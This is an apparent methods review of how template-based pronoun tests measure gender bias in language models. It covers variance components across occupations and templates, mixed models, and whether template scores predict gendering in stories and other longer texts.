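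The experiment with instructions gives a rough idea of how much the choice of templates matters. Before any instruction was added, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a male share of 73.3% for male-dominated jobs with the five indirect templates and 80.8% with all 25. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues acknowledge that results vary strongly between prompts and that some spurious associations with templates may remain. Properly estimating the uncertainty from template choice requires separate results for each template.

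The choice of jobs is just as selective. All 40 are at least 82% male or female, so the test can't show how the models treat less skewed jobs, such as accountant or photographer. *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (2023) avoids this problem by using national lists of occupations, including balanced ones: 314 from the United States, 235 from France, 2,415 from Norway and 3,325 from the United Kingdom. It combines them with 28 gendered words and six predicates, partly because Touileb had shown that such tests are sensitive to tense.

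### What should an unbiased model answer?

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues deliberately leave open how an ideal model would behave. They write that it would give men and women the same probability if the aim is balance between them, and use neutral words if the aim is to make no assumption about gender. A third option is to match the proportions of men and women in the workforce. The results for Llama-2-7B on the indirect templates look very different under each standard.

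| | Female-dominated jobs | Male-dominated jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Model's male share | 37.0% | 89.6% |
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% |
| Share of men in the workforce | 10.8% | 94.4% |
| Model's share of neutral answers | 3.9% | 3.5% |

If men and women should appear equally often, the model's main fault is in male-dominated jobs, where its share of men is about 40 points too high. If the shares should match the workforce, those jobs are nearly right, and the main fault is that the model makes receptionists and nurses men more than three times as often as it should. If the wording should be neutral, the model fails almost completely on both groups of jobs.

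In the labour statistics, the two groups of jobs are 4.9 apart in log-odds. On the indirect templates, only two of the ten models exaggerate this gap, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-Instruct. The other eight understate it.

That doesn't make those eight models fair. A model that reproduced the statistics exactly would write "he" about roofers 97% of the time, and a reader might never come across the other 3%. Gadhia and colleagues use the labour data as a reference point but say that models need not match it. Coreference tests don't need such a reference point because their sentences have right answers, so a system passes WinoBias if it is equally accurate on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. "I recently met a plumber" has no right answer, so a tester can measure the difference in pronouns between plumbers and receptionists but needs a standard to say how large it should be.

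## Estimating how much templates and occupations contribute

A crossed test gives one he-she log-odds value for every occupation in every template. From these values, the tester can calculate the variance components, which are the amounts of variation that come from the occupations, the templates and their interaction. These components show how precise a result is and whether adding templates or adding occupations would increase that precision more.

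### Dividing the variance

The invented table below has three jobs and three templates.

| | Template A | Template B | Template C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | -1.1 | -1.3 | -0.6 | -1.0 |
| accountant | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| engineer | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. **Interaction.** Without an interaction, each score would equal its row mean plus its column mean minus the overall mean. The nurse in template A would score -1.0 + 0.1 - 0.5 = -1.4, but the actual score is -1.1, a departure of 0.3. The squared departures for the whole table add up to 0.36. Dividing by (3 - 1) × (3 - 1) = 4 gives an interaction variance of 0.09.
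2. **Occupations.** The three row means have a variance of 2.25. Some of this comes from the interaction, because each mean covers only three templates. Subtracting 0.09 / 3 = 0.03 leaves 2.22.
3. **Templates.** The three column means have a variance of 0.16. Subtracting the same 0.03 leaves 0.13.

Occupations therefore account for 91% of the total, templates for 5% and the interaction for 4%.

With so few templates, the estimate of how much they contribute is very rough. If template effects are normally distributed, an estimated standard deviation of 0.4 from four templates is compatible with a true value from 0.23 to 1.5. With 50 templates, the range narrows to 0.33 to 0.50.

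### The precision of the average leaning

Suppose the tester wants to know how far a model leans towards "he" on average, and treats both the templates and the occupations as samples from larger sets. The variance of the measured average is

template variance / number of templates + occupation variance / number of occupations + interaction variance / (number of templates × number of occupations)

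The square root of this sum is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. The table uses invented standard deviations of 0.4 for templates, 1.2 for occupations and 0.3 for the interaction.

| Templates | Occupations | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 160 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 400 | 1,600 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 0.20 |
| 13 | 120 | 1,560 | 0.16 |

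For the first row, the sum is 0.16/4 + 1.44/40 + 0.09/160 = 0.077, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.28. Using ten times as many occupations reduces the standard error only to 0.21, because the four templates alone contribute 0.20. Adding only templates can't reduce it below 0.19, which is what the 40 occupations alone contribute, so adding some of each works best.

Treating the 160 prompts as independent measurements would give a standard error of only 0.10. An average leaning of 0.3 would then seem clearly different from zero, although the real uncertainty is almost as large as the leaning.

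This kind of planning comes from generalizability theory, a statistical framework for judging how reliable a measurement is. *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* describes its two stages. A generalizability study estimates the variance components, and a decision study uses them to predict how reliable other designs would be. The tester also has to decide which sources of variation are random and which are fixed. If the 40 occupations are the only ones of interest, they are fixed, so the standard error no longer includes the occupation term and, with four templates, falls from 0.28 to 0.20.

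Reliability also depends on what the tester wants to know. For the order of the occupations, a template effect shared by all of them doesn't matter, so the measure of reliability is

occupation variance / (occupation variance + interaction variance / number of templates)

With the invented figures, this is 0.94 for one template and 0.98 for four, where 1 is perfect. A single template would therefore rank the jobs well but estimate the model's average leaning poorly.

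### Differences between groups of jobs

The difference in average leaning between female-dominated and male-dominated jobs has a different standard error from the overall average. If both groups appear in the same templates, the template effect cancels. Variation between jobs also matters less, because only differences within each group add uncertainty. But the interaction between jobs and templates can matter much more.

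Suppose two groups of 20 jobs are 2.1 apart in log-odds and jobs within each group have a standard deviation of 0.6, giving an overall standard deviation of 1.2. The interaction standard deviation of 0.3 could arise because each job responds differently to each template, in which case averaging over jobs removes most of the interaction. Or some templates could widen the gap between the groups while others narrow it, and adding jobs would not average this out. The table compares these cases. In the last column, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 between templates, which accounts for about two thirds of the interaction variance.

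| Templates | Jobs in total | Standard error, interaction specific to each job | Standard error, interaction mostly shared by the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

A gap of 2.1 would be clear evidence in every row, but a gap of 0.5 would be convincing only in some, even though the overall interaction variance is the same across rows.

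The jobs in each group are also only a sample of words. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) describes the same problem in brain imaging. A brain region's stronger response to "chair" and "house" than to "run" and "pay" supports a claim about nouns and verbs only if the analysis allows for differences between individual words. In the paper's simulations, allowing for moderate differences between stimuli (the words or pictures shown) reduced the standardized effect, which is the effect divided by its uncertainty. The reduction averaged 17% with 64 stimuli and 16 participants, and 67% with 16 stimuli and 64 participants. Without this allowance, adding participants overstated the standardized effect even more, because it added precision about the same few stimuli. Adding templates would do the same in a test with only a few jobs per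 group.

### A mixed model for bias scores

Shrestha and colleagues applied this reasoning to masked language models. They used a mixed model, a regression that combines fixed effects, such as gender, with random effects, such as variation between templates. They started from the association score with the prior correction, calculated separately for male and female words. Their model can be written as

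association score = average + gender effect + template intercept + target-word intercept + residual

The target word is the job or trait in the sentence. A template intercept raises or lowers every score in one template, and a target-word intercept does the same for one job or trait. The gender effect is the bias score, which is the difference in scores between male and female words.

Shrestha and colleagues weighted each sentence by 1 divided by its pseudo-perplexity, which measures how surprising the words of a sentence are when the model predicts each one from the rest. In BERT-large, "She is a considerate person" scored 1.8 and "She is a concerned person" scored 13.8, so the first sentence counts almost eight times as much.

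The weights can change the result. Shrestha and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on traits related to conscientiousness and found significant bias in sentences with a pseudo-perplexity below 20, but rarely in less likely sentences. However, the gendered word also affects the pseudo-perplexity. If a model assigns "she" a higher probability than "he" with a certain job, the version with "she" tends to get more weight, so the weights partly reflect the association that the test is supposed to measure.

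They re-estimated the scores from two earlier studies. Among Bartl and colleagues' three occupation groups, only the score for female-dominated jobs changed much. The weights probably caused this change, because adding template and job intercepts doesn't alter the average difference between male and female words in a balanced crossed design. The other study was *Don't Forget About Pronouns* (2022) by Limisiewicz and Mareček, the source of the 104 nouns. Its score rose from 0.35 to 0.40, a statistically significant lean towards men.

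Shrestha and colleagues nevertheless called the bias in the 104 nouns small, because gender explained only 6% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.06). They use R² to measure effect size, and call values from 0.01 to 0.09 small and from 0.09 to 0.25 medium. They treat a model as unbiased if R² is below 0.01, even when the difference is statistically significant.

R² helps show how much other factors affect the scores, but it doesn't measure the size of the gender difference. The 104 nouns had a difference of 0.40 and an R² of 0.06. The balanced occupations from Bartl and colleagues had almost the same difference, 0.41, but an R² of 0.13, which counts as medium. If male and female words have equal weight, a difference of 0.40 contributes (0.40 / 2)² = 0.04 to the variance. An R² of 0.06 then implies a total variance of about 0.67, compared with 0.32 for the balanced occupations. The bias seems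 smaller in the 104 nouns because their scores vary more for other reasons. A tester could raise R² by choosing more similar words and templates.

### What a template intercept leaves out

In the model from Shrestha and colleagues, a template can raise or lower the scores for both genders, but it cannot favour one gender over the other. The invented example below shows why this restriction matters.

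| | Male words | Female words | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Template B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | -0.2 |
| Template C | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.4 |

Template C raises the scores for both genders, and the intercept accounts for this. Templates A and B have the same average score, so they get the same intercept, even though A strongly favours men and B slightly favours women. The model estimates a single gender effect of 0.4, so the variation in that effect across templates goes into the residual.

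A random slope would solve this problem by letting the gender effect differ between templates. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* illustrates the idea with birds that receive vitamin supplements in several woodlands. A random intercept lets egg mass differ between woodlands, while a random slope also lets the effect of the vitamins differ.

In a pronoun test, "he" and "she" are the two genders, and subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels the template intercept. The template effect on the he-she log-odds is the gender-by-template term, which the model omits, and the occupation effect is the gender-by-occupation term. The prior correction has already subtracted each template's he-she difference with the occupation hidden, but that difference can still vary between templates once the occupation is visible.

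The study's results suggest it varies a lot. Shrestha and colleagues used six templates for character and personality traits, four with the word "personality" and two without it (as in "my mother is cautious"). The table gives BERT-large's bias scores for three traits, with positive values favouring men.

| Trait | Without "personality" | With "personality" | All templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| empathy | 2.49 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
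| serenity | 1.95 | -0.32 | 0.47 |
| openness | 1.69 | -0.22 | 0.35 |

For empathy, the combined score of 0.99 describes neither kind of template. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the choice of template strongly affects whether a test detects bias, but their intercepts can't represent this effect. The model therefore probably understates the uncertainty of the combined score.

*Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* used simulations to measure how often such an omission produces false positives. When the data contain no true effect, a model should find a significant result about 5% of the time. An intercept-only model did so 6.9% of the time with four repetitions of the simulated measurements and 19.7% of the time with sixteen. With the necessary slopes included, the rates were 4.6% and 6.2%. The simulations tested a more complicated effect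 than a gender difference, but the cause is the same. More repetitions make the estimate look more precise without adding evidence about the variation that the model ignores.

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) included the missing terms in its study of a different kind of bias. It examined yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a visa or a loan, and let the effects of age, gender and race differ between questions. Its complete design also allowed a simpler calculation, which compared each group's average log-odds with a baseline group's within each template. The two methods gave very similar estimates and error bars. Someone testing pronoun bias could likewise calculate the gap between two groups of jobs in each template, then look at how much the gap varies between templates.

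### Prompt wording in recent evaluations

Several 2026 studies use variance components to estimate how much prompt wording affects a test score. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that wording had little effect on its own. In a safety test where language models judged the answers of other models, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. The interaction between wording and judge added 12.4%, so rewording affected some judges differently from others. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, all terms involving prompt wording totaled 2.7%.

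*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) also reports that prompts contribute little variance compared with other sources. It compared only three prompting strategies, including a request for step-by-step reasoning, so its evidence about prompts in general is limited.

These results don't show that templates matter little in pronoun tests. Messing requires alternative prompts to keep the same task, content and answer format and to differ only in how they ask the question. "The chef slept because" and "The chef said that" describe different events. In Messing's terms, they are closer to different test questions than to different wordings of one question, and differences between questions were the largest source of variance on MMLU.

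Messing's findings on uncertainty are more directly relevant. In tests of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included variation in judges and prompts. Treating the 160 invented prompts as independent gives a standard error 63% too small. In Messing's simulations, the usual confidence intervals also missed the true value more often as the number of questions grew, because the intervals shrank while the uncertainty from judges and prompts stayed the same.

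Bias test results can vary more than Messing's figures for wording suggest. *BiAxisBias* compared ways of allocating 200 responses per model on a test of agreement with stereotypes. It measured error against each model's average over 360 templates, which differed in the task, the role given to the model, the perspective and the tone. Using one template for all 200 responses gave an average error of 10.6 percentage points. Drawing 200 random combinations of statement and template reduced the error to 1.9 points and the share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order from 20.6% to 4.8%. Deliberately covering every condition gave an error of 1.8 points, hardly better than random sampling.

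The same approach would help a pronoun tester who can run only 200 prompts. With the invented standard deviations, testing 200 occupations in one template gives a standard error of 0.41 for the average leaning. Spreading those occupations randomly over 50 templates, with four in each, reduces it to 0.10. However, the occupations then don't all share the same template, so this design is less suitable for comparing individual occupations.

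An interaction can also make rankings unreliable. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed the safety scores of five models on four benchmarks, run with four scaffolds (the software that controls how a model works through a task). The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 58.8% of the random variance, so a model could do well on one benchmark and badly on another. The reliability of the models' overall ranking was only 0.25, although with so few models the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88. The study projected that using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the reliability to 0.51. An equally large interaction between occupations and templates would make a ranking of occupations depend heavily on the choice of templates.

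### The missing split for pronouns

A search found no published study that divides the variance in pronoun predictions among occupations, templates and their interaction. The data needed to do this already exist. OccuGender, for example, has 40 occupations in 50 templates.

*Prejudice and Volatility* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest published result, from tests of 12 models on more than 100 occupations. The study took sentence frames from Wikipedia and weighted them by frequency, so "The [occupation] said that" counted two and a half times as much as the next most common frame. For each occupation and frame, it measured how far male words, as a share of all male and female words, were from one half. It then split the average distance into "prejudice", the distance that remains when the male shares are averaged over frames first, and "volatility", the rest.

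Volatility made up about 23% of the total in ALBERT and less than 9% in every other model, including about 5% in GPT-2 and 1% in BERT. Volatility isn't the variance between templates, so a small share doesn't mean that the sentence hardly matters. The invented cases below show the difference, using two frames for one occupation.

| Male share in the two frames | Prejudice | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
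| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |

The male share varies by the same amount in the second and third cases, but volatility is above zero only when the frames favour different genders. Prejudice doesn't measure the effect of occupation either, because a model that gave every job a male share of 0.9 would have a high prejudice score.

This definition may also explain why Liu and colleagues found less prejudice but more volatility in the chat versions of Llama 2 than in the base versions. If training with human feedback moved the average closer to an even split, more frames would fall on opposite sides of that split, even if the sentence had no more influence than before. Liu and colleagues instead took the higher volatility as a sign that this training had left the models capricious.

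The table of 17 templates from Alnegheimish and colleagues gives a rough idea of the template component. The logarithms of its average ratios of "he" to "she" have a standard deviation of about 0.21, half the value in the invented example. The two groups of jobs in OccuGender are at least 2.6 apart in log-odds on the indirect templates, which implies a standard deviation of at least 1.3 between jobs. This suggests that pronoun odds vary much more between occupations than between templates. However, the figures come from different models, the 17 templates are similar to each other, and OccuGender includes only jobs with a very uneven gender split. Neither figure gives the size of the interaction.

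Even a complete split between template and occupation effects for one model might not apply to another copy trained in the same way. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (Tang and Jiang, 2022) compared five training runs of BERT that differed in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. For each run, 923 professions were put into sentences such as "___ is a nurse" to calculate the ratio of "he" to "she". The ratios from different runs had a correlation of only about 0.60. If the scores vary equally in every run, about 60% of the variation between professions is common to any two runs, and the rest is specific to each one.

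The large difference between nurses and plumbers may still be stable. Most of the 923 professions came from Wikipedia, and many may have similar scores, which would make their order change more easily. Correlations between ratios also depend heavily on a few very high values, whose influence logarithms would reduce. Tang and Jiang found that the prior correction was also unstable, because it relied on a single template with the profession hidden. An error in that baseline can change which gender most of the 923 professions seem to be associated with, but not their order.

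## Whether template scores predict gendering in ordinary text

A tester can measure a template score precisely without knowing what it predicts. The score measures how a model continues a sentence such as "The nurse said that", but people ask models for stories, reference letters and advice. Whether the score also predicts the gender a model gives nurses in those longer texts is a question of validity, meaning whether a test measures what its users think it measures.

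Instead of short templates, testers have used sentences from real text, as Alnegheimish and colleagues did with Wikipedia. Testers have also given the model a realistic writing task and recorded the gender of the person it writes about.

### Sentences from real text

Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky (2021), in *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*, introduced BUG, a set of 108,419 English sentences. They wrote 14 grammatical patterns that link a job title to a pronoun, and searched Wikipedia, medical abstracts and research papers on Covid-19 for matches. They used US employment figures to label each sentence as stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or neutral.

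The sentences are far more varied than templates. They average 30.6 words and contain 110,544 different words, while those in Winogender and WinoBias together average 14.3 words and contain 1,868 different words. But the tester gives up control over what the sentences mean. Annotators checked about 1,700 of them and found 85% correctly labeled. In one of the errors, a physician "respects her autonomy", and the pattern links "her" to the physician instead of the patient.

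Levy and colleagues found a stereotype effect in every system they tested. SpanBERT did 6.0 points better on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones, and three translation systems did 12.4 to 24.3 points better across eight target languages. Part of this gap may come from a general advantage for masculine pronouns, which make up 76% of the data. Male-dominated jobs are about twice as common in BUG as female-dominated ones, so stereotypical sentences probably contain "he" more often. If 85% of stereotypical sentences and 65% of anti-stereotypical ones had masculine pronouns, a system that did 48 points better on masculine pronouns would show a gap of almost 10 points without any occupational stereotype. The translation system m2m_100 had about that advantage, and its average gap was 17.5 points. These results come from the unbalanced data, but Levy and colleagues also published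 a balanced subset that would help separate the two effects.

BUG is also narrower than its realism suggests. Its text already gives the worker's gender, so the score counts errors and doesn't measure which gender a model would choose for a nurse in a story it wrote itself.

### From "accountant is" to bedtime stories

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested whether a short prompt predicts that choice. They used only a job title followed by "is", as in "accountant is", a prompt from the large test collection BIG-bench. They added the probabilities of 11 male next words, such as "he", "his" and "boy", and of 11 female ones, then scaled the totals to sum to 1.

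They compared the results with three writing tasks: a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have the job, a profile of an imaginary product user with the job, and a short paragraph about someone with the job, written for an English learner. The models wrote 30 or 64 texts per task for each of the 40 jobs in WinoBias. They counted a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and left out texts with no gendered pronouns.

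Lum and colleagues scored both kinds of test with the same three measures. The table gives the rank correlation between scores on the short prompt and scores on each task across seven models (three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM).

| Measure, averaged over jobs | Bedtime stories | User profiles | English exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality: distance between male and female shares | -0.07 | -0.25 | 0.18 |
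| Skew: male share minus female share | 0.57 | 0.54 | -0.39 |
| Stereotype: share of the stereotypical gender minus share of the other | 0.36 | -0.36 | 0.54 |

The nine correlations average 0.12, and none is statistically significant. But seven models are too few to rule out a relationship. A rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be significant, and an observed value of 0.12 is compatible with a true value from about -0.7 to 0.8.

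The short prompt also didn't predict which model would be least biased in the writing tasks. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the 13B model was the least biased on the short prompt by all three measures. It was also the least biased in three of the nine comparisons with writing tasks, which is the number expected by chance. Among all seven models, the one that was least biased on the short prompt was never the least biased in a writing task. If the nine comparisons were independent, picking models at random would miss all nine about 25% of the time, so this result isn't clearly worse than chance.

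Lum and colleagues also defined "least biased" oddly. They applied the term to the model with the lowest score, even if that score was negative, so a model that wrote "she" for everybody would count as the least biased on skew.

The short prompt is a poor example of a template test. "Accountant is" lacks an article, and "he" or "boy" would rarely come next. When Lum and colleagues tried ten versions of every prompt on Llama 2, the results varied significantly more between versions of the short prompt than between versions of a writing task. In an earlier version of the paper, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) measured stereotyping with WinoBias questions instead. Llama 2 13B again scored lowest of the three sizes on these questions, but it did not score lowest on any of the writing tasks. The failure therefore extends beyond one badly formed prompt, though this evidence comes from only three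 models.

### Ranking jobs instead of models

A test that is useless for ranking models may still show which jobs a model associates with women. In an appendix, Lum and colleagues took each of the three Llama 2 models and correlated the skew of the 40 jobs in the short prompt with their skew in each writing task. With one version of each prompt, the nine correlations average 0.36. When the skew is averaged over ten versions of both the short prompt and the writing task, they average 0.46 and range from 0.33 to 0.66.

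Both kinds of test put housekeepers and receptionists near the female end and carpenters and construction workers near the male end. They differed more on jobs in the middle, such as lawyer and baker, which came out relatively more male with the short prompt. The appendix also reports much lower correlations, from -0.38 to 0.26, between one version on one side and the ten-version average on the other, which is puzzling because the average should include the single version.

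Across jobs, the stereotype measure's ten-version correlations are strongly positive with the user profiles (0.67 to 0.89) but negative with the bedtime stories (-0.65 to -0.20). A difference in overall gender lean between the short prompt and the stories could explain this. In the invented example below, the short prompt leans male and the stories lean female.

| | Skew, short prompt | Skew, stories | Stereotype, short prompt | Stereotype, stories |
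|---|---|---|---|---|
| carpenter | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| receptionist | -0.3 | -0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The carpenter is 1.2 above the receptionist in both tests. But the carpenter's stereotype score is higher than the receptionist's with the short prompt and lower with the stories, which makes the correlation negative.

### Newer models

In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with 12 models and 18 occupations. In the short task, each model completed "[occupation] is" with one item from a list of gendered words. In the long tasks, it wrote stories and news reports. Their stereotype measure was almost the same as Lum and colleagues', with a score of 1 meaning that every answer follows the stereotype. In English, the models scored 0.5 to 0.8 on the short task, 0.1 to 0.4 in stories and about 0 in news.

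Feng and colleagues conclude that such scores depend on the task and language and aren't stable properties of a model. The fall in English is real, but a general lean towards women may cause part of it. In the news reports, the share of women exceeded the share of men by more than 0.6. Ten of the 18 occupations are stereotypically male, so with a lean of 0.6 the stereotype score can't be higher than 0.29, however strongly the model distinguishes between jobs. Log-odds would show the remaining difference better. Some of the news reports also had no identifiable gender, which pulls the score towards zero. In Chinese, the scores for the three tasks ranged from 0.2 to 0.7 and largely overlapped.

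The answer format can change how much bias a test measures, even when the question stays the same. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used gender questions from BBQ, a question-answering test of bias. When the text contained the answer, Llama 8B showed significant bias with multiple-choice answers and rating scales, but almost none when it answered freely.

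### Narratives across training stages

The OLMo 3 narratives of Gadhia and colleagues are closer to ordinary use than a single pronoun is, but they cover only 15 job titles. The researchers first searched for 284 titles in the data used for the first stage of post-training. They dropped titles that aren't ordinary jobs, kept 84 that appeared at least 500 times, and chose 15 of those with different shares of women.

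They collected 9,600 narratives from prompts that left the worker's gender open and another 9,600 from prompts that stated it. They then used a second language model, flan-t5-xl, to label the worker in each open narrative as male, female or neither. They tested this method on the narratives with a stated gender, where it was right for 90.5%, found no gender in 4.0% and chose the wrong one in 5.5%. Counting gendered pronouns, as Lum and colleagues did, would have worked badly because 15.9% of these narratives were in the first person and had none. The 90.5% is for all four checkpoints combined, so it doesn't show whether errors were more common for the base model.

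In the open narratives, the models made workers female at higher rates than in US labour statistics, except in the most male-dominated jobs, and the gap widened at every stage of post-training. The training data doesn't easily explain this, since female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in the data for the first stage, and most mentions of the 15 jobs referred to men.

Gadhia and colleagues' prompt for a 300-word narrative is still a template with a slot for the job, and its wording can affect the result. Apart from using a separate prompt for the base model, they varied only the job, the stated gender and whether the person had attended university. The university detail doubled the odds of a female character, nearly as large an effect as that of the first stage of post-training. The open prompt also told the model to fill in missing details and gave gender as an example, and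 *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* found that mentioning gender can shift a model's pronouns.

The study didn't run a short-template test on the same checkpoints, so it can't show whether one would have predicted the gendering in the narratives. Its general pattern matches OccuGender's, where instruction tuning also moved models towards "she" without removing the difference between jobs.

Long texts can also show differences that no pronoun score could detect, since a model could make half of its engineers women and still describe them differently from the men. When the prompt stated the gender, the first stage of post-training increased the variety of content by 0.99 standard deviations in narratives about men, but by only 0.27 in narratives about women. In *Biased Tales*, Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues found that children's stories written by models mentioned appearance-related attributes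 55% more often when the main character was a girl rather than a boy.

### Does real text bring the confounding back?

Real text lacks the main advantage of a crossed design. Nurses appear in hospitals and carpenters on building sites, so the effect of the job title is confounded with the effect of its context.

GAP, a coreference test built from Wikipedia, contains equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, but the feminine passages mention more people who could be mistaken for the right answer, and the pronoun is further from the right name. *The Gap on GAP* (2020) weights the passages to balance the known differences, but acknowledges that unknown differences may remain.

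*Counter-GAP* (Xie, Kocijan and colleagues, 2023) removed the differences by swapping the genders of all the characters in 1,002 passages from fiction, so that every passage existed in both versions. SpanBERT-large was 5.30 points more accurate on masculine pronouns than on feminine ones in GAP, but 3.19 points less accurate on masculine pronouns in the unaltered fiction. With the swapped versions included, it was 1.85 points more accurate on masculine pronouns. Chance could account for the 3.19-point gap, since there were only about 500 unaltered passages for each gender. Still, the two unmatched tests gave larger gaps than the matched one, and they favored opposite genders. These passages involve named people, not occupations, but a job title in real text can be confounded with its surroundings in the same way.

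The reply is that the surroundings are part of what a reader sees. If people usually ask for stories about nurses in hospitals, the hospital's effect on the pronoun belongs in an estimate of how models portray nurses. The disagreement can be stated as a choice between the two averages from the causal argument for crossed designs. The average that weights sentences by how often each job appears in them describes what readers would encounter, while the one that gives every job the same mix of sentences isolates the effect of the job title.

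This reply holds only if the text resembles the use in question. BUG's sentences come from an encyclopedia and medical research, and each fits one of 14 patterns. Weighting contexts by their frequency in such a collection would represent bedtime stories no better than weighting them equally.

### When two tests disagree

A low correlation between a template test and a writing task may simply mean that one of them is unreliable. Random error in either test weakens the correlation:

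observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first test × reliability of the second)

Two tests of exactly the same thing with reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 will have a correlation of only about 0.49. The large variation between versions of the short prompt suggests that unreliability contributed to the results of Lum and colleagues. Their skew correlations across jobs rose in eight of nine cases when they averaged ten versions on both sides, as expected if unreliability had lowered the correlations.

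Two perfectly reliable tests can also disagree because they measure different behaviour. A model might favour girls as the heroes of bedtime stories and men in product-user profiles, and both results would be correct. Across nine models, now including GPT-4 and Mixtral, the three writing tasks did disagree with one another, with average rank correlations of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18. If disagreement with the bedtime stories were a reason to reject the short prompt, it would also be a reason to reject the user profiles.

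None of the writing tasks can serve as the standard for how a model genders people in ordinary text, and Lum and colleagues warn that they haven't validated the tasks as realistic. Preceding text can also change a model's pronouns, and none of the tasks includes the earlier conversation that a real request might have. The developer of a story-writing app could find out which test better predicts gendering in that app by collecting real requests that name a job, recording the gender of the characters in the resulting stories, and comparing those results with each test's.
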